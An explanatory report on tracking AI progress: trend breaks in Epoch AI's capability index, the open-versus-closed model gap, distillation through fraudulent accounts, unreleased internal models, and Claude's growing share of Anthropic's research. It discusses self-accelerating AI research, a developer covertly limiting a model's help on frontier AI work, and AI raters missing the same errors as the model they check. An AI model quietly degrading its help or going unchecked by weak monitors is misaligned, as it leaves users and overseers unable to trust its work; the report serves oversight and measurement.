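AI assistance is the explanation for the jump that would matter most for an intelligence explosion, but the timing is evidence against it. Mythos Preview could not have helped with most of its own development, so any help must have come mainly from Opus 4.6 and earlier models. Anthropic's researchers thought Opus 4.6 roughly doubled their output. By Cotra's method, that would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, but making six months of progress in two would require it to be 3 times as fast. Anthropic credited the jump to human research, without giving details.

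Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. The next records were GPT-5.5 Pro in late April, 1.6 points above the trend line, and Claude Fable 5 in June, 0.5 points above it. No other model set a record before September, and by late August the trend line was 2.5 points above the best score. The April jump had therefore not become a faster trend on Epoch's index by the end of the summer, although METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up on the AECI.

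### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose progress of 14 ECI points a year suddenly doubles to 28. The best models then pull away from the old trend by 14 points a year, so they are 3.5 points above it after three months and 7 points above it after six. More generally:

months until detection = 12 × (points of excess needed) ÷ (extra points a year)

How far above the trend scores must be to show a speed-up depends on the noise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either side of its score. Three months after a doubling, the excess over the trend is barely larger than this uncertainty in one model's score. Models also scatter around the trend because some are better than others. Epoch AI's forecast range for the next record-setting model allows for both and extends five to six points above the trend line. A typical model would score above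 that range only about five months after the doubling.

Smaller speed-ups take far longer to detect. If AI doubled every researcher's output, the excess would take more than two years to reach six points. Analysts also have to wait for new models. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new record arrived every 53 days on average, but then nearly three months passed without one.

Using many models at once detects a speed-up sooner but produces false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores for worlds in which the pace of progress doubled at a known date. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months. The amount of noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. But in simulations with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average. Even if it never missed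 a real doubling, its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.38, or 2.6. An observer who had thought an acceleration 20% likely should then raise that estimate to 40%, which includes acceleration from any cause.

When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real data, they found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below their alarm threshold of 2, so a strict application of the rule would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. The date is also about five months too early, perhaps because a line with a single bend can't jump, so the fit turns a sudden rise in September into a gradual one that starts in spring.

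### The releases of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the ECI, a record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data as of 1 September, gives 168 for 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.05. Fable 5.2 was six points, or about five months, ahead of that line and just below the upper end of the interval.

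If the trend had not changed, a single new record would have had about a 5% chance of being that high. GPT-6 Astra had also set a record since September, so the chance that at least one of the two would be that high is closer to 10%. This is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence for the 2024 break, which comes from more than a dozen records over nearly two years.

*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed soon afterwards and matches Fable 5.2 on the index. With two companies at the same level, an error in one model's score is a less likely explanation for the six-point excess. An error could still affect both scores, because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra first scored 166, but its listed score had risen to 169 by the time Fable 5.2 overtook it. Revisions of that size could account for part of the excess.

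A larger model is a less convincing explanation than it was for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model is priced lower than version 5.1 and produces text up to 30% faster. A much bigger model would normally be slower and more expensive to run, although the company may still have used far more compute for training. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) also shows uneven gains over Claude Opus 5.5, minimal on some benchmarks and large on others, especially the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects.

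The apparent pace depends on where the measurement starts. The third column below gives the average rise from each earlier record to Fable 5.2's 174. The last column gives what that average would be if the pace had stayed at 14 points a year and Fable 5.2 were six points above that trend line.

| Starting record | Score | Points a year up to Fable 5.2 | Same, with no change in pace and one high score |
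|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | 21 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 158.6 | 23 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 27 | 28 |

Progress since June looks about twice as fast as the old trend. The rising figures in the third column may reflect an acceleration or just one unusually good generation of models on an unchanged trend, since both would produce almost the same figures.

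Scores from spring 2027 should separate these possibilities. If the old trend still holds and November's models were merely ahead of it, the trend line will reach 175 in early May 2027, and the best score may have barely risen by then. If November brought a lasting step up followed by the old pace, the best score should be about 181. If the pace has doubled, it should be about 188.

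## How far open models trail the frontier

Estimates published since late 2025 put open models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the gap. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, estimates range from four months to more than eleven.

### Lag and score difference

The horizontal gap, or lag, between open and closed models is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level. The vertical gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open score on a given date.

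The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI listed it at 151.6 points on the ECI that May. The best closed model when K2.6 was released, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 157.7, so the vertical gap was 6.1 points. The first closed model to pass 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so the lag was five months.

Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The vertical gap rose to 7.8 points, but the lag was still five months because Kimi K2.6 was level with the closed models of the previous November. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out, then drops. Analysts who measure it only on the days of open releases will therefore get a smaller number than those who average over all days.

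The pace of closed models connects the two gaps:

vertical gap ≈ lag in years × points the closed frontier gains per year

If closed models start to improve faster and open models stay the same number of months behind, the capability gap between them on any given date grows, so a widening gap might be a sign of acceleration.

### Epoch AI's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (three months in its headline), with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Open models scored an average of 7 points lower, with an interval from 0 to 14. The gap closed for a while in 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini.

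For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a vertical gap of 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. It describes this as slightly larger than the October estimate, but that is weak evidence that the gap grew, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed. Epoch AI measured the lag at each level of the index in October, but in May it measured the lag on each day and averaged the results.

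The scale of the index had also changed. In October, Epoch AI compared its 7-point gap to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were then about six points apart. By May, recalculated scores put the same two models less than three points apart. A 7-point gap in one edition of the index is therefore hard to compare with an 8-point gap in another.

The four-month figure also looks too short for a gap of 8 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, closed models take nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI itself compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

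Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as matching. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI refits the index to many randomly resampled versions of the benchmark data. An open model counts as matching a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of those versions. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher ECI score, the lag rose from four months to six. Six months is close to the seven from the conversion, and an exact match would be surprising because closed models improve in jumps.

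At 14 points a year, four months corresponds to 4.7 points. The lenient rule in effect lets an open model count as having caught up while it is still about three points behind. That is reasonable for someone asking how long ago the closed lead was too small to be sure of. But the fewer tests a model has taken, the more uncertain its score is, and the easier it is for the model to qualify. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a new way of estimating the index's uncertainty, and under the lenient rule such a change could alter the lag even if no model improved. The six-month figure is better for comparison with the lags that other groups report, since most of them require an open model to reach the closed model's score.

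### Missing models and unfinished gaps

Any estimate of the gap also depends on which models have been tested. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, one of the strongest open models of the spring, in April 2026, but it had no ECI score when Epoch AI did its analysis in May. Leaving out a leading open model makes the gap look too large.

The gap between public models leaves out models that closed companies have trained but not released, so it understates how far open models trail. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Claude Mythos, if that was in mid-February 2026, and the release of Claude Fable 5. The true gap could therefore be several months longer than the public one. But open developers also test their models before release, so adding the whole delay would overstate the gap.

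Counting abilities that no open model has reached yet is harder. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched its scores on several benchmarks on 20 January 2025. That 4.3-month lag could describe the gap as of September or as of January.

Dating the lag to September shows how long a closed lead lasts, which is the more interesting question, but it biases the answer for recent leads. Suppose open developers need three months to match half of all closed advances and twelve months to match the other half. Six months after a batch of advances, open models have matched only the first half, so the average measured lag is three months, while the true average is seven and a half. Dating each lag to the open release avoids this bias. It measures how long ago closed models first reached the level open models have now reached, but not how long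 open models will take to match today's best closed models.

### Private and public tests

The choice of benchmarks can matter more than any of this. A 2026 analysis used 17 benchmarks, split by whether outsiders could see the questions. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded when a closed model and an open model first passed each one. The times between those dates gave them about 110 lags.

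Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and were eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

The most likely explanation is that open developers tune their models more closely to known tests. They may fail to remove published questions from the training data, or train on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark. Closed developers can do this too, so the difference between private and public results shows only how much more the open developers do it. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

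Tuning may not account for all of the extra four months, because three other factors would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own servers and instead use another hosting company, where a faulty setup can make the model perform slightly worse. The private and public benchmarks also differ in subject, since all three reasoning tests were private. And some of the private tests were less private for closed developers, because OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

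Open models have also been slow to catch up on WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that showed no speed-up in Epoch AI's curve tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on these tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, they had not matched OpenAI's first generation of reasoning models, and several newer Chinese models had only matched DeepSeek's.

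Estimates of DeepSeek-R1's lag depend on the benchmark. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, its lag at release was 130 days, the time since o1-preview came out. On a set of reasoning benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell 12 points short of o1-preview, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. On WeirdML, even the updated version fell short. Someone who looked only at the Artificial Analysis result would have thought that open developers could copy a major advance in about four months.

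The gap also appears to be larger on long tasks. METR estimated that an open Kimi K2 model from November 2025 had a 50% time horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those figures are almost identical to the ones for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released more than eight months earlier.

Closed models also seem to do better in practical work. The October issue of *The Epoch Brief* reports that when Epoch AI tried open models on its own staff's work, they struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model of July 2026, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of agentic benchmarks. They still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic builds around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real jobs.

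### The forecast of parity on 3 December 2026

In mid-2026, a chart circulated on Twitter showing that open models' lag behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the chart that reached zero on about 3 December 2026. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) includes that date in its title but shows why nobody should rely on it.

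Dborin repeated the analysis on all 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had measured. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout. Only the coding lag changed dramatically, falling from 15 months to one or two. If coding counts as one of the 18, that fall would lower the overall average by about 0.8 months, so the other lags must have grown by an average of about 0.8 months to keep it flat. Dborin does report moderate growth in most of them. The same data could therefore support a forecast of parity by Christmas or of a slowly widening gap.

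No open model had caught up by 3 December. That day, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model 93 days behind. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, built for comparisons over time, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. The Intelligence Index also showed a clear gap, with the best open model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

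Cloutier and colleagues found another downward trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each era. That time roughly halved with each era, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and then 4.8 months for agents. Using new benchmarks for each era makes sense because old ones saturate, but it also makes the three times harder to compare.

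The last halving of the lag also depends on which closed model it is measured from. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of it and did better on their benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. By that measure the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is much less than a halving. With only three eras of data, extending this trend is no safer than extending the line on Dborin's chart.

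### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and later models

Open models improved quickly in the second half of 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open model yet at 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a 6- to 12-month lead. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks. Interconnects estimated the gap at 3–5 months, down from 6–9 months.

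Those judgments came within days, before most independent testing. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's top model at the time, on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The model could look ahead of OpenAI or behind it, depending on which benchmarks were selected. Mowshowitz argued in *On Kimi K3* that the model did better on benchmarks than in practice, and that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

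UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, also found Kimi K3 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the latest closed models. They assessed it jointly before its weights were public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Cyber has the most detailed record of any single field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI. The table lists these results beside Raschka's figures for general ability.

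| Open model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General suite, CAISI | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks, AISI | nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI, Barry | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis progress index, Raschka | 95 days at release |
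| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis progress index, Raschka | 64 days at release |
| Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis progress index, Raschka | 175 days at release |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the frontier by almost three months more on the long simulated attacks than on the narrow tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did even worse on the long attacks, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the long-attack results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, but they agree with METR's result for Kimi K2.

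AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its July figure of 4 to 7 months suggested that the gap was narrowing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, concludes that the gap has broadly held since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. That is a lag of four to five months, about twice its lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

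The open model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. By October, the best closed models had reached 171, so a lag of six to seven months came with a gap of 11 points. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also puts open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

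On general ability, open models' lag behind closed models shortened during the autumn, but the gap in scores widened. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after a closed model had reached its level, a lag one month shorter than Kimi K3's. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the progress index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That 31-point gap is unusually wide for a three-month lag. The best closed score had stayed between 323 and 337 from early June to the end of August, rising by less than 14 points in twelve weeks, but it rose by more than 31 points in the next ten weeks.

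The 93-day lag on 3 December is therefore a poor guide to when open models will match Fable 5.2. An open model should reach 368 by mid-February 2027 if it needs 95 days, as with Kimi K3, or by early May if it needs 175 days, as with Amazon Ergo.

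## What a change in the open-model gap can reveal

In the autumn of 2026, open models were fewer months behind closed ones than before, but more points behind. The gap has widened at times when AI was doing very little of the research, and faster AI progress can leave the measured gap unchanged or narrow it. A widening gap is still a natural sign to look for if self-improvement increases the leader's advantage, as Ord expects.

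### The argument from a widening gap

Suppose a leading company puts its best model to work on AI research before anyone else can use it. That model helps to build a better one, which helps to build the next, and followers fall further behind with each generation. A widening gap between public models is good evidence of this process only if four things are true:

- The leader's best model speeds up research noticeably more than the models its followers can use.
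- The leader can stop followers from using an equally good model.
- New methods reach followers more slowly than the leader finds them.
- The leader's progress appears in models that outsiders can test.

Frontier companies plausibly have a research advantage, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), which analyzes how companies with little compute compete, says frontier companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research than competitors can. It calls the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expects that to change within a few years.

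Companies have kept good models to themselves before. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, recall that OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months, longer than it kept GPT-4 secret. They think competition now forces companies to release models much sooner. But if AI sped up one company's research enough to put it well ahead, that company would no longer need to release its models so quickly.

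A lab can protect its lead by keeping its best model private, but this also hides the lead from anyone who compares public models. The gap between public models could therefore be least reliable as a measure of the real gap when the real gap is largest.

### Why an acceleration can narrow the gap

The gap between the best open and closed models averaged 8 ECI points in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. If both gain 14 points a year, open models are 8/14 of a year behind, or 6.9 months.

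If only the closed frontier doubles its pace, it gains 28 points over the next year while open models gain 14, so the gap grows to 22 points. Open models end the year 6 points above the frontier's starting level. The frontier passed that point after 2.6 months, so the lag at the end of the year is 9.4 months.

If open models and the frontier both double their pace, the gap stays at 8 points. The frontier then covers 8 points in 3.4 months, so the lag in months halves even though progress has sped up on both sides.

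Now suppose nobody speeds up, but the leaders start releasing their models three months later than before. The public frontier is then 3.5 points lower than it would have been. The visible gap narrows to 4.5 points and the visible lag to 3.9 months, but the real gap and lag stay the same.

These effects can also combine, as in the last row of the table:

| What changes | Visible gap after a year | Visible lag | Real gap | Real lag |
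|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 points | 6.9 months | 8 points | 6.9 months |
| Only the frontier doubles its pace | 22 points | 9.4 months | 22 points | 9.4 months |
| Both sides double their pace | 8 points | 3.4 months | 8 points | 3.4 months |
| Leaders release three months later | 4.5 points | 3.9 months | 8 points | 6.9 months |
| Only the frontier doubles its pace, and leaders release six months later | 8 points | 3.4 months | 22 points | 9.4 months |

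In that last case, the leaders are really 22 points ahead, but the visible gap and lag are the same as if both sides had doubled their pace. An observer could tell the two cases apart only from the open models' own scores, which would have risen by 14 points instead of 28.

An acceleration can therefore widen the measured gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged. Changes in the gap depend on the difference between how fast open and closed models improve, so they can't show how fast either is improving.

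For a while, tracking the gap and the lag together can help show whether the frontier has sped up or open developers have slowed down. If only the frontier speeds up, the gap immediately starts growing by more than a point a month, but the lag stays the same for almost seven months because open models are still passing levels that the frontier reached at its old pace. Anyone who tracks only the lag will miss the acceleration during that time. If open developers instead slow to 7 points a year, the gap and the lag both start growing immediately, the lag by half a month every month. A wider gap with a steady lag therefore suggests that the frontier has sped up. The figures from autumn 2026 fit that explanation better than a slowdown among open developers, although one strong release after a quiet summer would produce the same pattern.

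### How companies with less compute keep up

Unequal compute could widen the gap without any help from AI. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

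Open models are only months behind the leading models, which is surprising given their developers' tenfold disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI considers three ways for a company with less compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

Open-model companies probably don't have an advantage in inventing new methods. Scarce compute gives companies such as DeepSeek a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. But testing ideas takes compute too, and some methods help more in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

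Copying a method can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months and with little public information. According to a secondhand account in Epoch AI's analysis, Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. But a company that copies a method perfectly still has to train a new model, which might take three months. If leaders double their pace, the follower falls 7 points behind in those three months instead of 3.5.

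Secrecy has done less to stop copying than some people expected. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes a forecast that the gap between open and closed models would widen because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. The essay found that the gap seemed to be closing instead.

Interconnects predicts that open models will stay closest to the frontier in coding, because developers can train them on public code and check the results automatically. A narrow coding gap is therefore weak evidence against self-acceleration, even though coding is one of the areas where self-acceleration should appear first.

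### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's output, usually called distillation, helps followers more than copying does. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones using about 800,000 examples. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on the mathematics but only 34% on the science. A distilled model can therefore look close to the frontier on one benchmark and far from it on another.

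From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less. Developers that are behind still have to run their own reinforcement learning.

Companies seem to distil competitors' models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But it gives specific evidence, such as request data that matched the public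 profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The case against Kimi K3 is less clear. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled it from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Some researchers thought the evidence was lacking and pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot announced K3 about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, so any distillation from that model must have come late in K3's training. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

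Distillation makes the gap harder to interpret. If the leaders accelerate and keep releasing their models, followers get better training data, so the gap may barely widen. If the leaders block distillation or hold their models back, the gap may widen even though nobody has accelerated. Buck and Anders add that distilled models make open developers' algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are.

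### Using the leader's model as a researcher

A follower could also use the leader's latest model for research. Suppose a leader uses its first model to build a second and the second to build a third, then sells access to the third. A follower could use that third model to build a fourth without having to develop the first two. Self-improvement would then make it easier for followers to catch up, and the gap could stay narrow even during an intelligence explosion.

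But the leader can use the third model before selling it, and by the time the follower has finished its research and training, the leader may have a fourth. The follower also needs enough compute to run many AI researchers, which followers usually lack. Above all, the leader could keep its best model for its own staff, limit how much outsiders can use it, or sell only weaker or more specialised products. A follower could get around all these limits by stealing the weights.

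Anthropic restricted access in this way in June 2026. According to the document published with Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), the company had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or chip design. Anthropic explained that recent models could accelerate their own development, and estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

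At first, users could not tell when the limits applied. After researchers protested, Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests (Fortune, 2026). By a rough comparison, Opus 4.8 is four ECI points weaker, which is only a few months of progress.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research. Howard argued that to slow self-improvement, the leading company should bar only itself from using the model for this work. Others could then catch up, but the frontier would not advance.

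It is unclear how well such limits work. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but the three companies still got millions of answers from it. If the limits do work, they also widen the gap by blocking followers, and an observer would find it hard to separate that effect from the effect of faster research at Anthropic.

### When open developers stop releasing weights

A developer can change the gap by keeping one model closed. If Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi K2.6 private in April 2026, the best open model with an ECI score would have been Z.ai's GLM-5.1. In Epoch AI's data, the vertical gap would have been only 1.7 points wider, but the lag would have grown from five months to more than eight, because GPT-5 had narrowly passed GLM-5.1's score the previous August.

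Companies often change their minds about whether to release their models openly. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI "the path forward", but Meta later moved towards closed models. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed. Baidu moved towards openness and released the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights during the summer. Governments can also intervene. According to the same report, Washington was debating a ban at the same time, but decided against it.

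### The test of September 2024

OpenAI's first reasoning model provides a historical test. Open models had caught up with closed models on the ECI in July 2024. OpenAI reopened the gap in September with o1-preview, and DeepSeek largely closed it with R1 the following January, although not on WeirdML.

AI did little of the research behind either model. The best 50% horizons at the time were no more than about an hour. The gap widened after people at OpenAI devised a new method, and people at DeepSeek then worked out how to reproduce much of the result, using about a tenth of the training compute if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is right. An observer who took the widening gap as a sign of self-acceleration would have been wrong.

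The visible gap was also misleading before September. Buck and Anders trace o1 back to a project called Q*, which existed by November 2023, so OpenAI had been working on the new method for at least eight months when open models drew level in July 2024. R1 came out four months after o1-preview but fourteen months after November 2023. Fourteen months overstates the lead, because Q* was an early research project and not a finished model. Still, the gap looked closed while OpenAI had an important advantage that outsiders couldn't measure.

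Cloutier and colleagues see the same cycle in every era of language models. One company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. If the gap widens in every cycle, a widening gap is about as likely without self-acceleration as with it.

A gap that failed to close would be stronger evidence. Open models took eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model. If none has matched Claude Fable 5.2 by late July 2027, catching up will have taken longer this time. Growing inequality in compute could also cause such a delay, but the usual cycle of invention and copying would no longer be enough to explain it.

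### Other gaps to measure

Comparing the leading closed companies with each other avoids some of these problems. They differ less from each other in compute than from most open developers, and the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's decision to release weights. If one company's AI were compounding its lead, that company should pull away from its nearest rival as well as from open models. Anyone with a public index can check this, and METR has compared Anthropic with the whole field in a similar way. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the ECI, so neither was visibly pulling away. But this comparison would not reveal an acceleration that both companies shared.

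The gap between internal and released models is a more direct measure of what a leader is keeping for itself, and it may have mattered in the summer of 2026. Mozilla puts the ECI gap between open and closed models at five points on 1 September, down from an average of eight in the spring. But Willison noticed that the value of coding-agent use per researcher at OpenAI had risen from around $150 a day in July to about $600 by late August, and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. That model's first ECI score was 166, 3.5 points above the best public model on 1 September. If Willison guessed correctly, the gap between open and closed models, including unreleased ones, was at least 8.5 points and had not narrowed since the spring.

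This gap should be measured in both months and points. A company that holds each model for four months before release has internal models 4.7 points ahead of its products when the frontier gains 14 points a year, but 9.3 points ahead when it gains 28. A longer delay at the same pace of progress would suggest more secrecy, more safety testing or too little compute to serve customers. A wider gap in points with the same delay would suggest faster progress, but not what caused it.

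Only the companies can make this measurement now. Anthropic voluntarily published test results for Claude Mythos about a month after its staff began using the model. According to Buck and Anders, California's SB 53 requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. These reports could also include the date staff first used each model and the model's score on a fixed index. Outside evaluators such as METR, AISI and CAISI could run the tests and publish only the difference in score between the best internal model and the best released one, which would reveal less to competitors than full results.

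## AI's share of research work and its effect on researchers' output

Some internal records come closer to showing what causes faster progress. These include how much of the research AI does, how much code it writes, and how much more researchers get done with its help. But most of these records measure activity, which can grow much faster than research progress.

### The share of work that AI leads

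Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures exclude work that people supervise closely. An engineer who has Claude write a program but directs each step is still leading the work, so Claude can write nearly all of a company's code while leading only a quarter of its research.

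Anthropic's own models rated the work. They can review far more of it than people could, but they may miss the same problems as the model that did it, and a new rater could change the figure even if the work stayed the same. An earlier statistic has the same weakness. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Another Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly finished the task without needing corrections, so a session could count as a success even if it contained a mistake that the engineer missed.

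The share also depends on what counts as work. A comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI nearly useless as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose people lead as much work as before, and everything Claude leads is extra. Total work is then:

total work ÷ work led by people = 1 ÷ (1 − automation share)

When Claude leads 26% of the work, the total is 1.35 times what people lead. If people keep leading as much work as before, a 50% share would double the total and a 90% share would multiply it by ten. But if Claude has taken over work that people would otherwise have done, and they have not replaced it, the total has not grown. Claude's share has risen quickly, from under 1% to 26%, but most of the possible effect on output is still ahead. This calculation leaves out the help that AI gives with work that people lead.

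Some of the extra work done with AI is worth less than the human time it would otherwise have taken. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

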